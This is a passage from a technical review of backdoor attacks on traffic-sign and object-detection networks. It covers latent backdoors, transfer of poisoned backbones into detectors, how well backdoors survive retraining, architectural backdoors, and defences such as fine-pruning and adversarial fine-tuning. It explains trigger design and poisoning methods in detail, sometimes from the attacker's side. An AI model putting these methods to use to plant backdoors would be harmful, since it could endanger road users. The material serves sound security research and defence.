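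An attacker who only poisons the training images can expect a modest effect in this setting. The larger effect requires editing the finished network, which also lowers clean accuracy somewhat. A factor of 10 may be the better choice for the attacker, because it leaves clean accuracy only 1.4 points below that of a detector without the backdoor and still lowers accuracy by 20.5 points when the sticker is present.

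### Latent backdoors

Yao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Regula Sub-rosa*, designed a backdoor that lets the attacker choose the label even though the developer replaces the network's head. They call the pre-trained network the teacher and the developer's retrained network the student. The backdoor is "latent" because the teacher has no label for the attacker's target class. It activates once a student learns that class.

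The method ties the trigger to an internal representation, meaning the set of features that the network computes at one of its middle layers. Suppose the attacker wants future students to see a stop sign wherever the trigger appears. The attacker collects some pictures of stop signs and alters the teacher until any image with the trigger produces almost the same features as a real stop sign. In the notation used earlier, with f for the layers up to that point, T for adding the trigger, x for any sign and s for a stop sign:

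f(T(x)) ≈ f(s)

The developer then freezes f and trains a new head g on clean images, including images of stop signs. Since g receives nearly the same input in both cases, it gives nearly the same output:

g(f(T(x))) ≈ g(f(s))

If g has learned to label stop signs correctly, it will also label triggered signs "stop". The random starting weights no longer matter, because the developer's own training connects these features to the right label.

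The attacker trains such a teacher to keep its ordinary classification error low, so that it stays accurate, while also reducing the distance between the features of triggered images and those of the target class. The attacker then restores the teacher's original output layer, which has no label for the target, so a customer who tests the teacher cannot see triggered images being assigned that label.

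The traffic-sign experiment used a teacher model for German signs, with 43 classes and about 39,000 training images, and a student model for US signs, with 17 classes and about 3,700 images. The network had six convolutional and two fully connected layers. Yao and colleagues planted the backdoor at the sixth layer, and training the student changed only the last two layers. They picked a US class at random as the target and gave the attacker 50 images of it, which they removed from the student's training set. The trigger was a square in the bottom right corner that covered 4% of the image.

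In the student, the trigger produced the target label on 100% of test images. The student's accuracy on images without the trigger was 85.6%, compared with 84.7% for a student of a teacher with no backdoor. The test images were German signs that the attacker had set aside, but Yao and colleagues say that US test images gave a matching success rate. With one image of the target class instead of 50, the average success rate over 20 runs was 70.1%.

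This success depended on the trigger's pattern. The attacker first computed colours that already pushed the teacher's features towards the target class, then altered the network. When Yao and colleagues used 100 random patterns instead, the success rate stayed below 20%. This attacker gains control over the label but has to use the computed pattern, whereas Gu and colleagues' attacker could choose an ordinary yellow note.

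Yao and colleagues also tried a version where the attacker has no images from the student's dataset. They used smartphone photographs of stop signs on US streets as the target examples (the paper mentions 10 pictures in one place and 16 in another). The attack again succeeded 100% of the time, with clean accuracy of 88.8%. With a single photograph, its success rate averaged 67.1%. The photographs replaced only the attacker's examples of stop signs, and the account of the test doesn't mention a printed trigger on a real sign, although Yao and colleagues present it as a real-world attack. Stop signs may also be a favourable target, because German and American ones look almost alike and a teacher trained on German signs should already have suitable features for them.

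The student networks in these experiments were classifiers, which assigned one label to a picture of a sign without having to find the sign in a street scene. The trigger always occupied the same corner of the picture, which for a round or octagonal sign may lie partly off the sign. In a detector, the sticker's position would vary within the proposed boxes. The 100% result is therefore not directly comparable with the detection results from the Swedish experiment, and it may overstate what the same backdoor would do inside a detector.

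### What the latent backdoor needs from the developer

The attack works only if the developer does not retrain the poisoned layers. Yao and colleagues tested this on a 16-layer face-recognition network with a backdoor at the 14th layer. Retraining any earlier layer of the student network reduced the attack's success rate to 0%. The researchers did not repeat the test on traffic signs, where the backdoor was at the last convolutional layer. Planting the backdoor earlier made the attack much less successful, because the earlier layers have so many outputs that the attacker's training often failed to converge. They suggest that an attacker with more data and computing power might succeed at these earlier layers.

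The attacker has some influence over which layers the developer freezes. Suppliers of pre-trained networks often give advice on this, and Yao and colleagues assume that the attacker does too and that the developer follows it. The developer also has a reason to comply, because with a training set of fixed size, the face-recognition student's accuracy fell as more of its layers were retrained. Freezing remains a standard assumption in security research. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) describes fine-tuning as mainly updating the new classifier, while generally freezing the pre-trained encoder or changing it only slightly.

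Two other countermeasures did badly on the face-recognition task. Blurring the input images brought the attack's success rate below 20% only when clean accuracy had fallen below 65%. Removing the neurons that contribute least to classification and then retraining also lowered the success rate, but clean accuracy was below 11.5% by the end.

### Other sign datasets and later studies

Several other studies put backdoors in traffic-sign networks, though most of them poison the network's own training data. *Backdoor Attacks in Neural Networks* (Rehman, Ekelhart and Mayer, 2019) systematically evaluated poisoning attacks on several sign datasets. *FIGhost* (2025) used fluorescent ink as a trigger for sign detectors and reported that the backdoor lowered their mean average precision on clean images by only 0.14% on average. These studies give some evidence that the attack is not limited to the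 dataset and old design of the first poisoned detector. They don't show what happens when a developer puts a new head on the poisoned network.

*Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* describes the closest experiment to a second transfer of the original backdoor between traffic-sign networks, in which a German sign classifier was retrained on Belgian signs. A backdoor of Gu and colleagues' type faded slowly, while one set by hand in the weights disappeared after a single pass through the data. Gu and colleagues published their code and data, but no direct replication of the Swedish experiment seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. The evidence for the 8.6-point loss therefore still comes from one pair of retrained detectors.

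Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) retested the latent backdoor in *Poison-then-Hide*, but not on traffic signs. They compared it with other attacks on networks that they then fine-tuned in full, using house numbers, satellite photographs and tissue samples. The latent backdoor mostly failed. In one test on satellite photographs, its success rate was 2% both before and after fine-tuning.

On tissue samples, the latent backdoor's success rate was 1.9% when Jin and colleagues counted only images that the trigger changed from another label to the target. The rate appeared better, at 57.0%, when the count included images that already belonged to the target class, one of only two in the dataset. Success rates reported for traffic signs may be inflated in the same way if the test images include the target class.

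Jin and colleagues' own attack survived full fine-tuning far more often. They optimised the trigger against several simulated versions of the customer's fine-tuned network. They also trained the poisoned network on both the backdoor and a task like the customer's, then suppressed the backdoor before release. In a test where attacker and customer used different collections of satellite photographs, adding the trigger changed the network's classification to the target class, "parking lot", for 87.5% of the eligible images. The attacker had to know the kind of task in advance and have examples of the target class. That is a modest requirement for road signs, since an attacker can photograph stop signs in the street. However, nobody appears to have tried this attack on a sign detector.

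## Experiments that moved a backdoor from an image classifier to an object detector

The Swedish detector got its backdoor from a network that already detected and classified road signs. Liu and colleagues tested the harder case, in which the developer starts from a general image classifier. They poisoned ImageNet classifiers, used them as frozen backbones for Faster R-CNN and measured how often the trigger still worked. Ordinary backdoors almost never worked, but one designed to carry over to new tasks usually did. The figures come from their 2023 preprint, and the *International Journal of Computer Vision* published the study in June 2025.

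### Ordinary backdoors under a new detection head

Most of the tests used ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network. Liu and colleagues poisoned its training images so that the classifier would label any picture containing the trigger as "banana". They then attached the detector's new layers and trained only those, on 10% of the available detection images. They did this with both ImageNet photographs that come with bounding boxes and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with 80 object classes.

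The researchers placed the trigger at random positions in the test images. The attack succeeded if the detector drew a box around the trigger and labelled it "banana", so a success meant detecting an object that wasn't there. The patch triggers measured 80 by 80 pixels and covered about 3.5% of a test image.

The table gives each attack's best ImageNet detection result, averaged over five runs, alongside the classifier result at the same poisoning rate. The COCO column gives the single figure reported for each attack with "banana" as the target.

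| Attack | Trigger or method | Classifier | ImageNet detector | COCO detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Small patch | 99.99% | 0.03% | 0.04% |
| Blended | Faint picture laid over the photograph | 99.99% | 9.37% | 1.63% |
| SIG | Faint stripes | 99.83% | 1.32% | 6.90% |
| SSBA | Faint pattern that differs between images | 99.99% | 0.00% | 1.16% |
| ADBA | Backdoor meant to survive copying into another network | 98.80% | 1.78% | 3.11% |
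| Input-aware | Pattern computed for each image | 96.67% | 1.45% | 3.19% |
| WaNet | Slight warping of the image | 96.44% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Pre-trained Trojan | Patch with the texture of the target class | 100.00% | 88.20% | 99.00% |

BadNets, the patch attack of Gu and colleagues, worked on nearly every classifier input but almost never in the detector. Raising the share of poisoned training images from 0.1% to 10% only increased its detector success rate from 0.01% to 0.03%. Blended was the exception among the conventional attacks. Its detector success rate rose from 0.03% to 1.37% and then 9.37% as the poisoning rate increased, so some of that backdoor evidently reached the detector.

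Success rates of 1% or 2% are hard to interpret because a detector can mistake an odd pattern for a banana without any backdoor, and the table for these attacks has no success rate for a detector with a clean backbone. The scoring also suits patches best. Blended and WaNet change the whole image, so there is no particular spot where a false box should appear.

Performance on clean images gave little sign of the backdoors. The detector with an unpoisoned backbone had an mAP of 54.76, and those with poisoned backbones scored between 52.10 and 54.37. The detector backdoored with the pre-trained Trojan attack, which Liu and colleagues designed, scored 53.72.

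### A backdoor designed to change tasks

The pre-trained Trojan differs from the older attacks in what the trigger looks like and in how the classifier learns it.

The trigger starts as an ordinary picture, such as a flower or a cartoon character. A separate network then repaints it with the colours and texture of the target class, which it takes from about 40 photographs of that class. This is style transfer, a technique from artistic image generation. It compares textures by recording which features are active together. If F_c(h,w) is the activation of feature c at position (h,w), in a layer with C features on a grid of H by W cells, each pair of features c and d gets the number

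G_cd = (1/CHW)·Σ F_c(h,w)·F_d(h,w)

with the sum taken over all positions. A ripe banana has dark specks on yellow, so the entry for "yellow" and "dark speck" is large wherever in the picture the banana lies. Training the repainting network reduces the difference between these numbers for the trigger and for the banana photographs. A second term in the loss keeps the outline of the original picture recognisable.

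Most attacks train the classifier on ordinary photographs with the trigger pasted on. Liu and colleagues instead put the trigger on a blank white image, at random sizes and positions, and labelled the result "banana". They added 1,300 such images, about 0.1% of the ImageNet training set. An attacker who can add images to that set does not need to control the training.

On COCO, the attack produced boxes with the target label for 99.00% of triggers when the target was "banana", 93.80% for "umbrella", 87.50% for "orange" and 86.64% for "zebra". All four targets are classes in both the attacker's classifier and the developer's detector. When the developer built a segmentation model, which marks the pixels of each object, the attack had success rates of 88.90% to 99.60%.

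### Features that both tasks use

Liu and colleagues argue that the older attacks failed partly because classification and detection rely on different high-level features. Poisoning a classifier can store the trigger in features that are useful mainly for classification. These features remain in a frozen backbone, but the detector's new head may give them little weight. Both tasks use simple features such as texture, so a trigger with the target's texture is more likely to produce the label the attacker wants.

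An experiment that varied the number of reference photographs supports this. With "zebra" as the target, Liu and colleagues designed triggers using between 5 and 60 photographs and poisoned a new classifier with each trigger.

| Reference photographs | Classifier | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 14.80% |
| 10 | 100% | 41.70% |
| 20 | 100% | 65.10% |
| 30 | 100% | 78.00% |
| 40 | 100% | 91.40% |
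| 50 | 100% | 89.20% |
| 60 | 100% | 88.98% |

All seven triggers worked perfectly on the classifier, but their success rates in the detector varied by a factor of six, so a supplier or customer who tested only the classifier could not have known which triggers would work best in the detector.

These numbers have another possible explanation. More photographs make the trigger look more like a zebra, and a detector without a backdoor might also draw a "zebra" box around a zebra-striped patch. Showing the same triggers to a detector with a clean ResNet-50 backbone would test this, but the main tables give no result for that test.

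Other results count against this explanation. When Liu and colleagues pasted the textured banana trigger onto ordinary photographs for the poisoning, the attack's success rate on the detector was 20.35% instead of 88.20%. The triggers had the same design, so the trigger's appearance alone probably accounts for no more than about a fifth of the cases. Making the texture ten times as important in the design lowered the success rate to 23.91%, but it should have raised the rate if the detector were only recognising a banana. In later tests with other networks, detectors with clean backbones responded to the trigger in 0.70% of cases or none.

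*Context is the Key* (2024) also suggests that backdoors carry over between tasks through shared features, though in a different kind of model. It examined vision transformers that switch tasks based on examples in the input, without a new head. A backdoor trained on semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel, also strongly affected depth estimation and the outlining of single objects. The paper suggests that these tasks depend on the same information about the picture's contents. However, these models share nearly all their weights between tasks, so the result is only indirect evidence about a backbone with a newly trained head.

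### The trigger and its surroundings

A classifier learns to associate the trigger with the surrounding image, but a detector's box leaves out most of those surroundings. ResNet-50 forms this association easily because it averages its features over the entire image before it chooses a label.

Liu and colleagues tested this by changing only the background on which the classifier learned the trigger.

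| Background of the poisoned training images | Success rate in the detector |
|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 20.35% |
| Plain grey | 66.21% |
| Plain black | 70.21% |
| Plain white | 88.20% |

Removing the background photographs raised the success rate by at least 45 percentage points, which is strong evidence that surroundings matter. But this doesn't explain why the success rate was about 20 points higher on white backgrounds than on grey or black ones, which are just as empty.

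The success rate also rose with the width of the patch, from 42.10% at 40 pixels to 67.34% at 60 pixels, and levelled off at about 88% to 90% at 80 and 100 pixels. This fits the idea that the trigger has to fill a region by itself, since a smaller patch affects fewer cells of the feature map.

*BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes CorruptEncoder, an attack on networks to which users add a classifier. It strengthens a backdoor by breaking the link between the trigger and the background, so that the network concentrates on the trigger. Separating the trigger from its background may therefore also help when the task does not change.

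Texture and blank backgrounds seem to work only in combination. Texture with ordinary photographs gave 20.35%, and blank backgrounds with the weakly textured trigger from five photographs gave 14.80%. The two tests used different target classes, so the numbers are only roughly comparable.

Neither test separates the effect of the new head from that of the change of task. By the gradient argument, a new head should stop an ordinary trigger from producing its chosen label even if the task stays the same. To measure the two effects separately, Liu and colleagues would have had to retrain a classifier on the same poisoned backbones and compare it with the detector. *TrojanZoo* found that most of the attacks it tested were insensitive to the classifier placed on top, which makes the change of task a likelier cause. But the latent-backdoor experiments with signs found success rates below 20% for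 triggers not computed for the network, so the loss of the old head may explain part of the collapse.

### Encoders trained without labels

Many newer backbones learn from unlabelled images. One training method, SimCLR, makes altered copies of each photograph and trains the network to give similar features to copies of the same photograph and dissimilar features to copies of different photographs. The resulting network, called an encoder, has no list of classes, so the attacker cannot simply label images containing the trigger as "banana".

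BadEncoder, which Jia, Liu and Gong published in 2022, solves this problem by training a clean encoder further until images with the trigger produce nearly the same features as reference images of the target. This method applies the principle of the latent backdoor to the encoder's output.

Liu and colleagues used the same approach with their own trigger. They maximised the average cosine similarity between the features of 1,300 trigger images on blank backgrounds and those of 40 reference photographs. Cosine similarity is 1 if two lists of features point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. A second term in the objective kept the features of clean images close to those from the original encoder. This term used a small sample of training images from the later task, so the attacker knew something about the developer's data.

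| Encoder | Classifier success | Detector success | Clean classifier accuracy | Clean detector mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | – | 67.76% | 46.63 |
| BadEncoder | 73.71% | 0.40% | 62.95% | 48.80 |
| Pre-trained Trojan | 98.38% | 37.60% | 65.76% | 51.23 |

BadEncoder had a lower success rate in the classifier to begin with, but that rate was still far too high to explain the drop to 0.40% in the detector. The attack probably failed there because it matches features averaged over a whole image, while the detector classifies individual regions. The average can resemble that of a banana image even when no single region of the feature map does.

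The pre-trained Trojan was much more effective than BadEncoder, but less than half as effective as it was in the ImageNet classifier trained with labels. Both backdoored encoders gave higher mAP on clean images than the clean encoder, possibly because the extra training suited them to the later task. The encoder with the more effective backdoor had the highest mAP, so a customer comparing the three on clean images would have picked it.

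Liu and colleagues also tried their attack on ViTAEv2, a family of vision transformers, with COCO as the detection task. These models were too large for them to train from scratch, so they implanted the backdoor by training already trained networks further on a small set of images. The attack success rate was 52.90% for the network with 0.1 billion parameters and 55.60% for the one with 0.6 billion. In the smaller network, the backdoor lowered classification accuracy from 84.71% to 80.76% and detection mAP from 54.60 to 50.10, drops that someone with the clean version could notice by comparing the two.

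The 0.70% control result mentioned above comes from the clean version of that smaller network. In the same row, the paper lists a 100% success rate for the trigger on the clean classifier, which had no backdoor. Either that entry is a mistake or any such classifier would classify the textured patch as a banana. In the second case, success on the classifier would not be evidence of a backdoor, but the detector results would still be valid because the clean detector hardly responded to the trigger.

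### False cars in driving images

In one test, Liu and colleagues trained two detectors, SMOKE and ImVoxelNet, on KITTI, a public collection of road scenes recorded from a moving vehicle. Both detectors estimate the position and size of objects in three dimensions from camera images. Their backbones came from ImageNet classifiers poisoned with "car" as the target class.

The trigger produced a false car in 11.86% of cases with SMOKE and 10.40% with ImVoxelNet. Both rates were zero with clean backbones, so the backdoor carried over, though its effect was far weaker than on COCO.

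Detectors with poisoned backbones were also less precise on clean images. On the moderately difficult part of the test, SMOKE's average precision fell from 13.97 to 11.96 and ImVoxelNet's from 18.16 to 15.22. Across all three difficulty levels, the poisoned backbones lowered the detectors' scores by 13% to 21%. Liu and colleagues consider the clean performance comparable to the published results for these detectors, but a developer who had trained the same detector on a clean backbone would probably notice the difference.

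The paper does not make clear whether the KITTI backbones were frozen. It describes fine-tuning the detectors with the backbones replaced, but says that other details follow the main experiments, where the backbone stayed fixed. Whether they were frozen affects how to interpret the result, because the attack's success rate on ImageNet detection also fell below 20% when Liu and colleagues retrained the later parts of the backbone.

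Their pictures show triggers on walls and road signs, but they counted how often the detector reported a car that wasn't there. A driving system might brake for such a car. The experiment does not show whether the sign under the trigger kept its label.

### Why the two transfer experiments differ

The results with an ordinary patch as the trigger look contradictory. The Swedish detector classified 8.6 percentage points fewer signs correctly than a clean one, while the same type of backdoor had almost no measured effect in the ImageNet and COCO detectors. Both experiments kept the convolutional layers fixed but differed in most other respects.

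| | Gu and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network that the attacker poisoned | Detector for US signs | Image classifier |
| Developer's task | Swedish signs | Everyday objects |
| Position of the patch | On the sign | Random |
| Outcome counted | Signs no longer classified correctly | New boxes with the target label |

The difference in measured outcomes alone could account for most of the gap. Suppose a patch caused a COCO detector to mislabel 9% of objects, about the size of the Swedish effect. If those errors were spread evenly over the other 79 classes, about 0.1% of the objects would be labeled "banana". The measured rate for the patch attack on COCO was 0.04%. A near-zero rate for one chosen label is therefore compatible with a much higher overall error rate.

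Creating a false detection is also harder than changing the label of a real object. Faster R-CNN's region proposal network first has to mark the patch as a possible object, and clean training does not teach it to do that for a plain square on a wall or against the sky. The network already proposes a box for a road sign, so a sticker on the sign only has to change the label. The random placement in Liu and colleagues' test probably made an ordinary backdoor look weaker than it would be on an object.

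Gu and colleagues' attacker started from a road-sign detector, and so also avoided both problems that Liu and colleagues identify. The 8.6-point loss is therefore a poor estimate of the loss in a sign detector built on a general image classifier.

The 88.20% success rate is also hard to apply to road signs. In a camera frame of 1,000 by 600 pixels, a square covering 3.5% of the image would be about 145 pixels wide, three times the width of a 48-pixel stop sign. Even the smallest patch in the size test, which had a quarter of that area, would be wider than the sign. A sticker that fits on a sign is much smaller, and the detector would process it together with the sign around it.

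### The test that is still missing

Neither experiment transferred a backdoor from an ordinary image classifier to a traffic-sign detector and then checked for wrong labels and missed signs. Such a test would put the trigger on signs of realistic size, count the two kinds of error separately, and compare the results with those of a detector built on a clean backbone. It would also need several training runs, because the errors may differ from one trained detector to the next.

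Liu and colleagues could have partly answered this question with COCO, since stop signs are one of its 80 classes. They instead chose fruit, umbrellas and zebras as their targets, and did not report how the trigger affected objects beneath it.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have closed this gap, though recent research has dealt with parts of the question. The survey by Abbasi and colleagues lists backdoors that spread through pre-trained encoders as an open problem and notes the lack of standard benchmarks that cover several vision tasks.

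Some research shows that backdoors in newer encoders can carry over to a different task. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (2025) poisons the image encoder of models that describe pictures or answer questions about them. After the encoder was trained further on 30,000 clean images, the attack still succeeded in 94.17% of cases on average. These models output text and do not have to place a box around the trigger, so the attack avoids one of the main obstacles it would face in detection.

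Jin and colleagues tested their attack on ResNet-50 and on two widely used encoders, CLIP and DINOv2. CLIP was harder to backdoor than ResNet-50, possibly because its features shift more during clean fine-tuning. They tested only classification tasks and do not claim that the backdoor would transfer to an unrelated task. *Secure Transfer Learning* includes traffic signs among its datasets, again with a classifier on top of the encoder.

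Other studies attack the detector directly rather than through an inherited backbone. *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning* (2025) covers detectors that search for whatever object the user names. The attacker plants the backdoor while adapting the detector to a new task. *FIGhost*, which includes attacks that hide traffic signs, also poisons the sign detector directly.

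Results from convolutional backbones may not carry over to transformers, which divide an image into patches and combine information from all of them. *PASTA* (2026) reports that a trigger a vision transformer learned at one position also works in neighbouring patches, and that training with several positions extends the effect, so the exact placement of a sticker could matter less. Huang and colleagues observed that a trigger can draw almost all of an encoder's attention away from the rest of the picture. If the same happened inside a detector, the sign's features could become too weak for the detector to find it, even if the trigger was not linked to a target class. Researchers could test this prediction on current systems such as the *DINOv3* detector, whose detection layers are trained on a frozen transformer.

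## Experiments on how much retraining removes

The two main transfer experiments on detectors kept the backbone's convolutional layers fixed, which helps the attacker. Many developers retrain part of the backbone, and some start from a complete detector that someone else has trained. Retraining can adjust or replace weights, but it does not change the network's structure, meaning the connections between layers and any fixed calculations along them. How much of a backdoor remains depends largely on whether it relies on weights that are adjusted, weights that are replaced, or the structure.

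### Retraining the later stages of a poisoned backbone

Liu and colleagues tried to remove their own backdoor by retraining. They started from the detector that drew a "banana" box around 88.20% of triggers and trained its backbone further on clean images from the detection task. The backbone, ResNet-50, has five stages. They never changed the first two stages, which respond to simple features and which developers often leave alone.

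| Stages retrained | Share of the backbone's weights |
|---|---|
| 5 | 64% |
| 4 and 5 | 94% |
| 3, 4 and 5 | 99% |

The shares follow from the standard ResNet-50 design, so even the mildest setting could change nearly two-thirds of the weights. Liu and colleagues tried each setting at learning rates of 0.0004 and 0.0001, about a third and a twelfth of the initial rate for the head. After six epochs (passes through the training images), the trigger succeeded less than 20% of the time. They report this single bound for the whole experiment and rates of 10% to 20% for part of it, so readers cannot rank the stages or the learning rates from these numbers.

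Retraining also improved the detector's results on clean images. Liu and colleagues suspect that the backdoor and ordinary recognition share many neurons. This fits the gradient argument, in which clean training corrects only the neurons that clean images activate. Their trigger has the texture of a banana, and real bananas activate the same features. Relying on features found in ordinary images helped the backdoor carry over to a new task, but it probably also allowed retraining to weaken the backdoor.

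Part of the remaining success may come from the trigger's appearance, although clean detectors hardly responded to it in other tests.

According to the paper's ethical statement, full fine-tuning can remove the backdoor. But none of the runs retrained the whole backbone, and the attack's success rate did not reach zero. The paper's list of limitations includes a more cautious claim, that fine-tuning may weaken the attack to some extent.

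The attacker and the developer both used ImageNet photographs in this test. Retraining on road signs might change the features more, because road signs look less like the attacker's ImageNet photographs, or it might change them less, because a small sign dataset allows fewer training steps.

### Three backdoors in a traffic-sign classifier

*Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* compares three ways of hiding a backdoor. The attacker trains VGG-11, a small image classifier, on 19,829 pictures of German road signs in ten classes. The user then fine-tunes it on a Belgian dataset of 3,158 pictures in ten matching classes. The trigger is a 3-by-3-pixel checkerboard in the bottom left corner of a picture 32 pixels wide. The attack counts as successful if the classifier gives any wrong label.

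The attacker released only networks that classified at least 75% of clean German signs correctly and whose accuracy fell by at least half when the trigger was present. During fine-tuning on clean Belgian signs, the backdoor from poisoned data faded slowly, and the one edited into the weights by hand disappeared after one epoch. The one built into the network's structure remained after many epochs.

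The study doesn't explain why the hand-edited backdoor disappeared so quickly, but its results on CIFAR-10, a collection of small everyday pictures, suggest a reason. An ordinary network classified 81.4% of the clean pictures correctly, compared with 81.2% for a network backdoored by data poisoning and 77.0% for one edited by hand. Training on poisoned data fits the weights to the clean task and the backdoor together. Hand-edited weights haven't been fitted this way, so clean training may change them more.

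The matching classes probably helped the poisoned backdoor last through retraining. A user with the same ten kinds of sign has little reason to discard the old output layer, which contains the learned connection between the attacker's trigger and a wrong label. But a developer who adds a new detection head breaks that connection before training begins.

### Why new weights do not remove a structural backdoor

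To build the third kind, the attacker adds a connection from the input image to a pooling layer near the end of the network. This connection performs a calculation with no trainable weights, and the result is close to zero for most images but very large for images containing the trigger. The pooling layer adds the result to its normal output, so when the trigger is present, later layers receive features that barely reflect the real sign.

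The calculation uses functions that rise very steeply with brightness. With the settings in the study's first version, a white pixel produces a value of about 224, and a pixel halfway between mid-grey and white produces about 0.01. The backdoor in this version was triggered by a small white square, which ordinary photographs can also contain. When such a square sets off the backdoor during training, the training pushes the network to correct the effect. Some networks learned to compute the same signal a second time and subtract it.

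The improved version responds only when black and white pixels appear within the same small area. This rarely happens in clean images, so training on them has almost nothing to correct. An ordinary trigger neuron survives clean training for the same reason, but a developer can erase it by retraining from random weights. Doing so doesn't remove the structural backdoor, because it isn't stored in the weights.

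The study tested how much retraining removes by giving the networks new random weights and training them from scratch on photographs of 12 celebrities. The poisoned and hand-edited backdoors had no effect afterwards. The structural backdoor's trigger still cut accuracy by a factor of about eight, to the level of random guessing. In one set of examples, the network labelled every picture containing the trigger as Will Smith.

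The attacker could not have chosen the label that the backdoor produced, because the added signal reaches all outputs in the same way and the weights after it determine the predicted class. The label occasionally changed during the Belgian fine-tuning as the weights changed. A structural backdoor of this type can make a network misread signs, but it cannot reliably make the network read a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

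The researchers also ran an automatic search for network structures that respond badly to a trigger. Within a few epochs, training changed the weights enough to remove the backdoors the search had found. To last, a backdoor therefore needs a path from the image to the output on which no trainable weight can cancel the signal.

The experiments tested only classifiers. Converting a classifier to a detector could remove this particular backdoor by accident, because Girshick's method replaces the last pooling layer, where the attacker's addition sits, with region-of-interest pooling. A similar addition in the convolutional layers could remain.

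The danger also shifts from the downloaded weights to the attacker's code. A developer who copies that code gets the extra connection even if they discard the weights, but loading the weights into trusted code does not add it.

### Backdoors in a complete detector

Developers can also download a trained detector and fine-tune it on their own images. Chan and colleagues tested this by poisoning Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 during training on COCO. They then fine-tuned both on clean images from Pascal VOC, a smaller collection whose 20 classes all appear among COCO's 80. The target class was "person".

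The table gives success rates for Faster R-CNN first and YOLOv3 second. The middle column comes from detectors that Chan and colleagues poisoned directly on VOC, without clean fine-tuning. It is a better baseline than the COCO figures, because those come from different test images.

| Effect of the trigger | Poisoned on COCO, tested on COCO | Poisoned on VOC, tested on VOC | Poisoned on COCO, fine-tuned on clean VOC |
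|---|---|---|---|
| Detector invents a person | 95.4% / 95.8% | 98.1% / 98.3% | 93.8% / 92.1% |
| Detector misses a person | 80.0% / 57.4% | 67.3% / 55.3% | 63.0% / 50.9% |
| Object at the trigger becomes "person" | 62.8% / 59.4% | 88.2% / 75.7% | 18.1% / 17.6% |
| All objects become "person" | 47.4% / 48.5% | 61.5% / 75.7% | 13.9% / 14.5% |

Fine-tuning on clean data did little to remove backdoors that made the detector report nonexistent people or miss real ones. Their success rates were only four to six percentage points lower than in detectors poisoned directly on VOC. Backdoors that caused wrong labels were much less persistent. When the trigger affected a single object, their success rates were 58 to 70 points lower than in the directly poisoned detectors.

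According to Chan and colleagues, this is because the detector only needs to recognise the trigger to detect a person who isn't there, but to change an object's label it has to combine the trigger with the object's features, which differ between the two datasets for some classes. In VOC, for example, "tv" includes computer monitors and other screens, while COCO has a separate class for laptops. After fine-tuning, the trigger made the detector label only 5% of VOC's "tv" objects as people, compared with 38% of cars.

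If this explanation is right, the country a car is sold in could affect how well a backdoor survives retraining. Stop signs look almost the same in many countries, so a backdoor that acts on them might outlast one that acts on signs with a different design in each country. Nobody appears to have tested this.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Dangerous Cloak*, studied a T-shirt that makes its wearer disappear from a detector's output. When the victim fine-tuned a pre-trained model that already contained the backdoor, the attack still worked in 78% of video frames on average on CenterNet, a one-stage detector. When the attacker trained the final detector, the average was above 98% in most filming conditions. The fine-tuning result agrees with Chan and colleagues' finding that a backdoor that makes objects disappear can survive further training, although a person is a much larger object than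 a distant road sign.

These high survival rates do not apply to a developer who takes only the backbone. A complete detector also includes a proposal network that has learned to react to the trigger, and classifying layers whose weights already link the trigger's features to the attacker's outcome. Fine-tuning starts from those weights instead of small random ones. The detector also learned the backdoor from boxes, so the link between trigger and outcome does not depend on the whole photograph, as it can in a classifier.

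In Gu and colleagues' test on Swedish traffic signs, new fully connected layers removed most of the backdoor's effect, a result between the two cases. Replacing a few layers can therefore weaken a backdoor more than adjusting a whole detector does, though the attacks and datasets in these studies differ too much for an exact comparison.

### Fine-pruning

Ordinary fine-tuning leaves silent trigger neurons alone. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) adds a step that removes them:

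1. The developer runs clean images through the network and records the average activation of each neuron in a late convolutional layer.
2. The developer disables the neurons with the lowest averages first and keeps checking accuracy on clean images.
3. Pruning stops when accuracy falls below a level the developer has chosen.
4. The developer fine-tunes the remaining network on clean images.

Pruning targets a backdoor in neurons that clean images do not use, and fine-tuning targets one in neurons that they do use.

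This method works less well in detectors. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, a study from May 2026, tested it on two convolutional detectors, FCOS and YOLOv5, and on DINO, which has a transformer in its detection head (this is not the DINOv3 backbone). Pruning alone lowered the attack success rate below 50% only after removing more than 50% of the neurons in YOLOv5, 60% in DINO and 70% in FCOS. By then the detectors also performed badly on clean images.

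Triggered objects did not regain their correct labels either, so the attack success rate fell because the detector was failing, not because it had been repaired. For attacks that make objects disappear, more pruning increased the success rate, because a damaged detector misses more objects with or without a trigger.

### Adversarial fine-tuning

The same study proposes a method that looks for substitutes for the unknown trigger. The developer needs only the suspect detector and a small set of clean images with correct boxes. The method repeats three steps:

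1. It picks an object that the detector already finds reliably. This makes it less likely that the next step merely exploits an ordinary weakness.
2. It computes a faint change to the pixels inside the object's box that makes the detector mislabel the object or lose it. Each colour value may change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.
3. It trains the detector to give the correct answer on both the original and the altered image.

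Adding the trigger to an image is an easy way to cause an error in a backdoored detector. The search for a harmful change tends to find the trigger or a change close to it, and the training then stops that change from causing the error.

The developer does not know whether the attacker wanted a wrong label or a missed object, so the search aims at both. Let τ be the confidence threshold for reporting an object, s_wrong the highest score of any incorrect class and s_max the highest score of any class. The search tries to reduce two losses:

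L_label = log(1 + exp(τ − s_wrong))

L_missing = log(1 + exp(s_max − τ))

The first loss falls as an incorrect class gains confidence, and the second falls as all classes lose confidence. The method gives more weight to whichever loss is smaller. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the correct class scores 0.9 and the best incorrect class scores 0.3. The losses are then 0.80 and 0.91, and their weights are 53% and 47%. The search therefore puts slightly more weight on producing a wrong label than on lowering confidence in every class, but still pursues both. A further term favours one high-confidence incorrect class over several low-confidence ones.

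During the repair, an additional loss acts only on the predictions for the chosen object:

L_repair = log(1 + exp(τ − s_true)) + log(1 + exp(s_wrong − τ))

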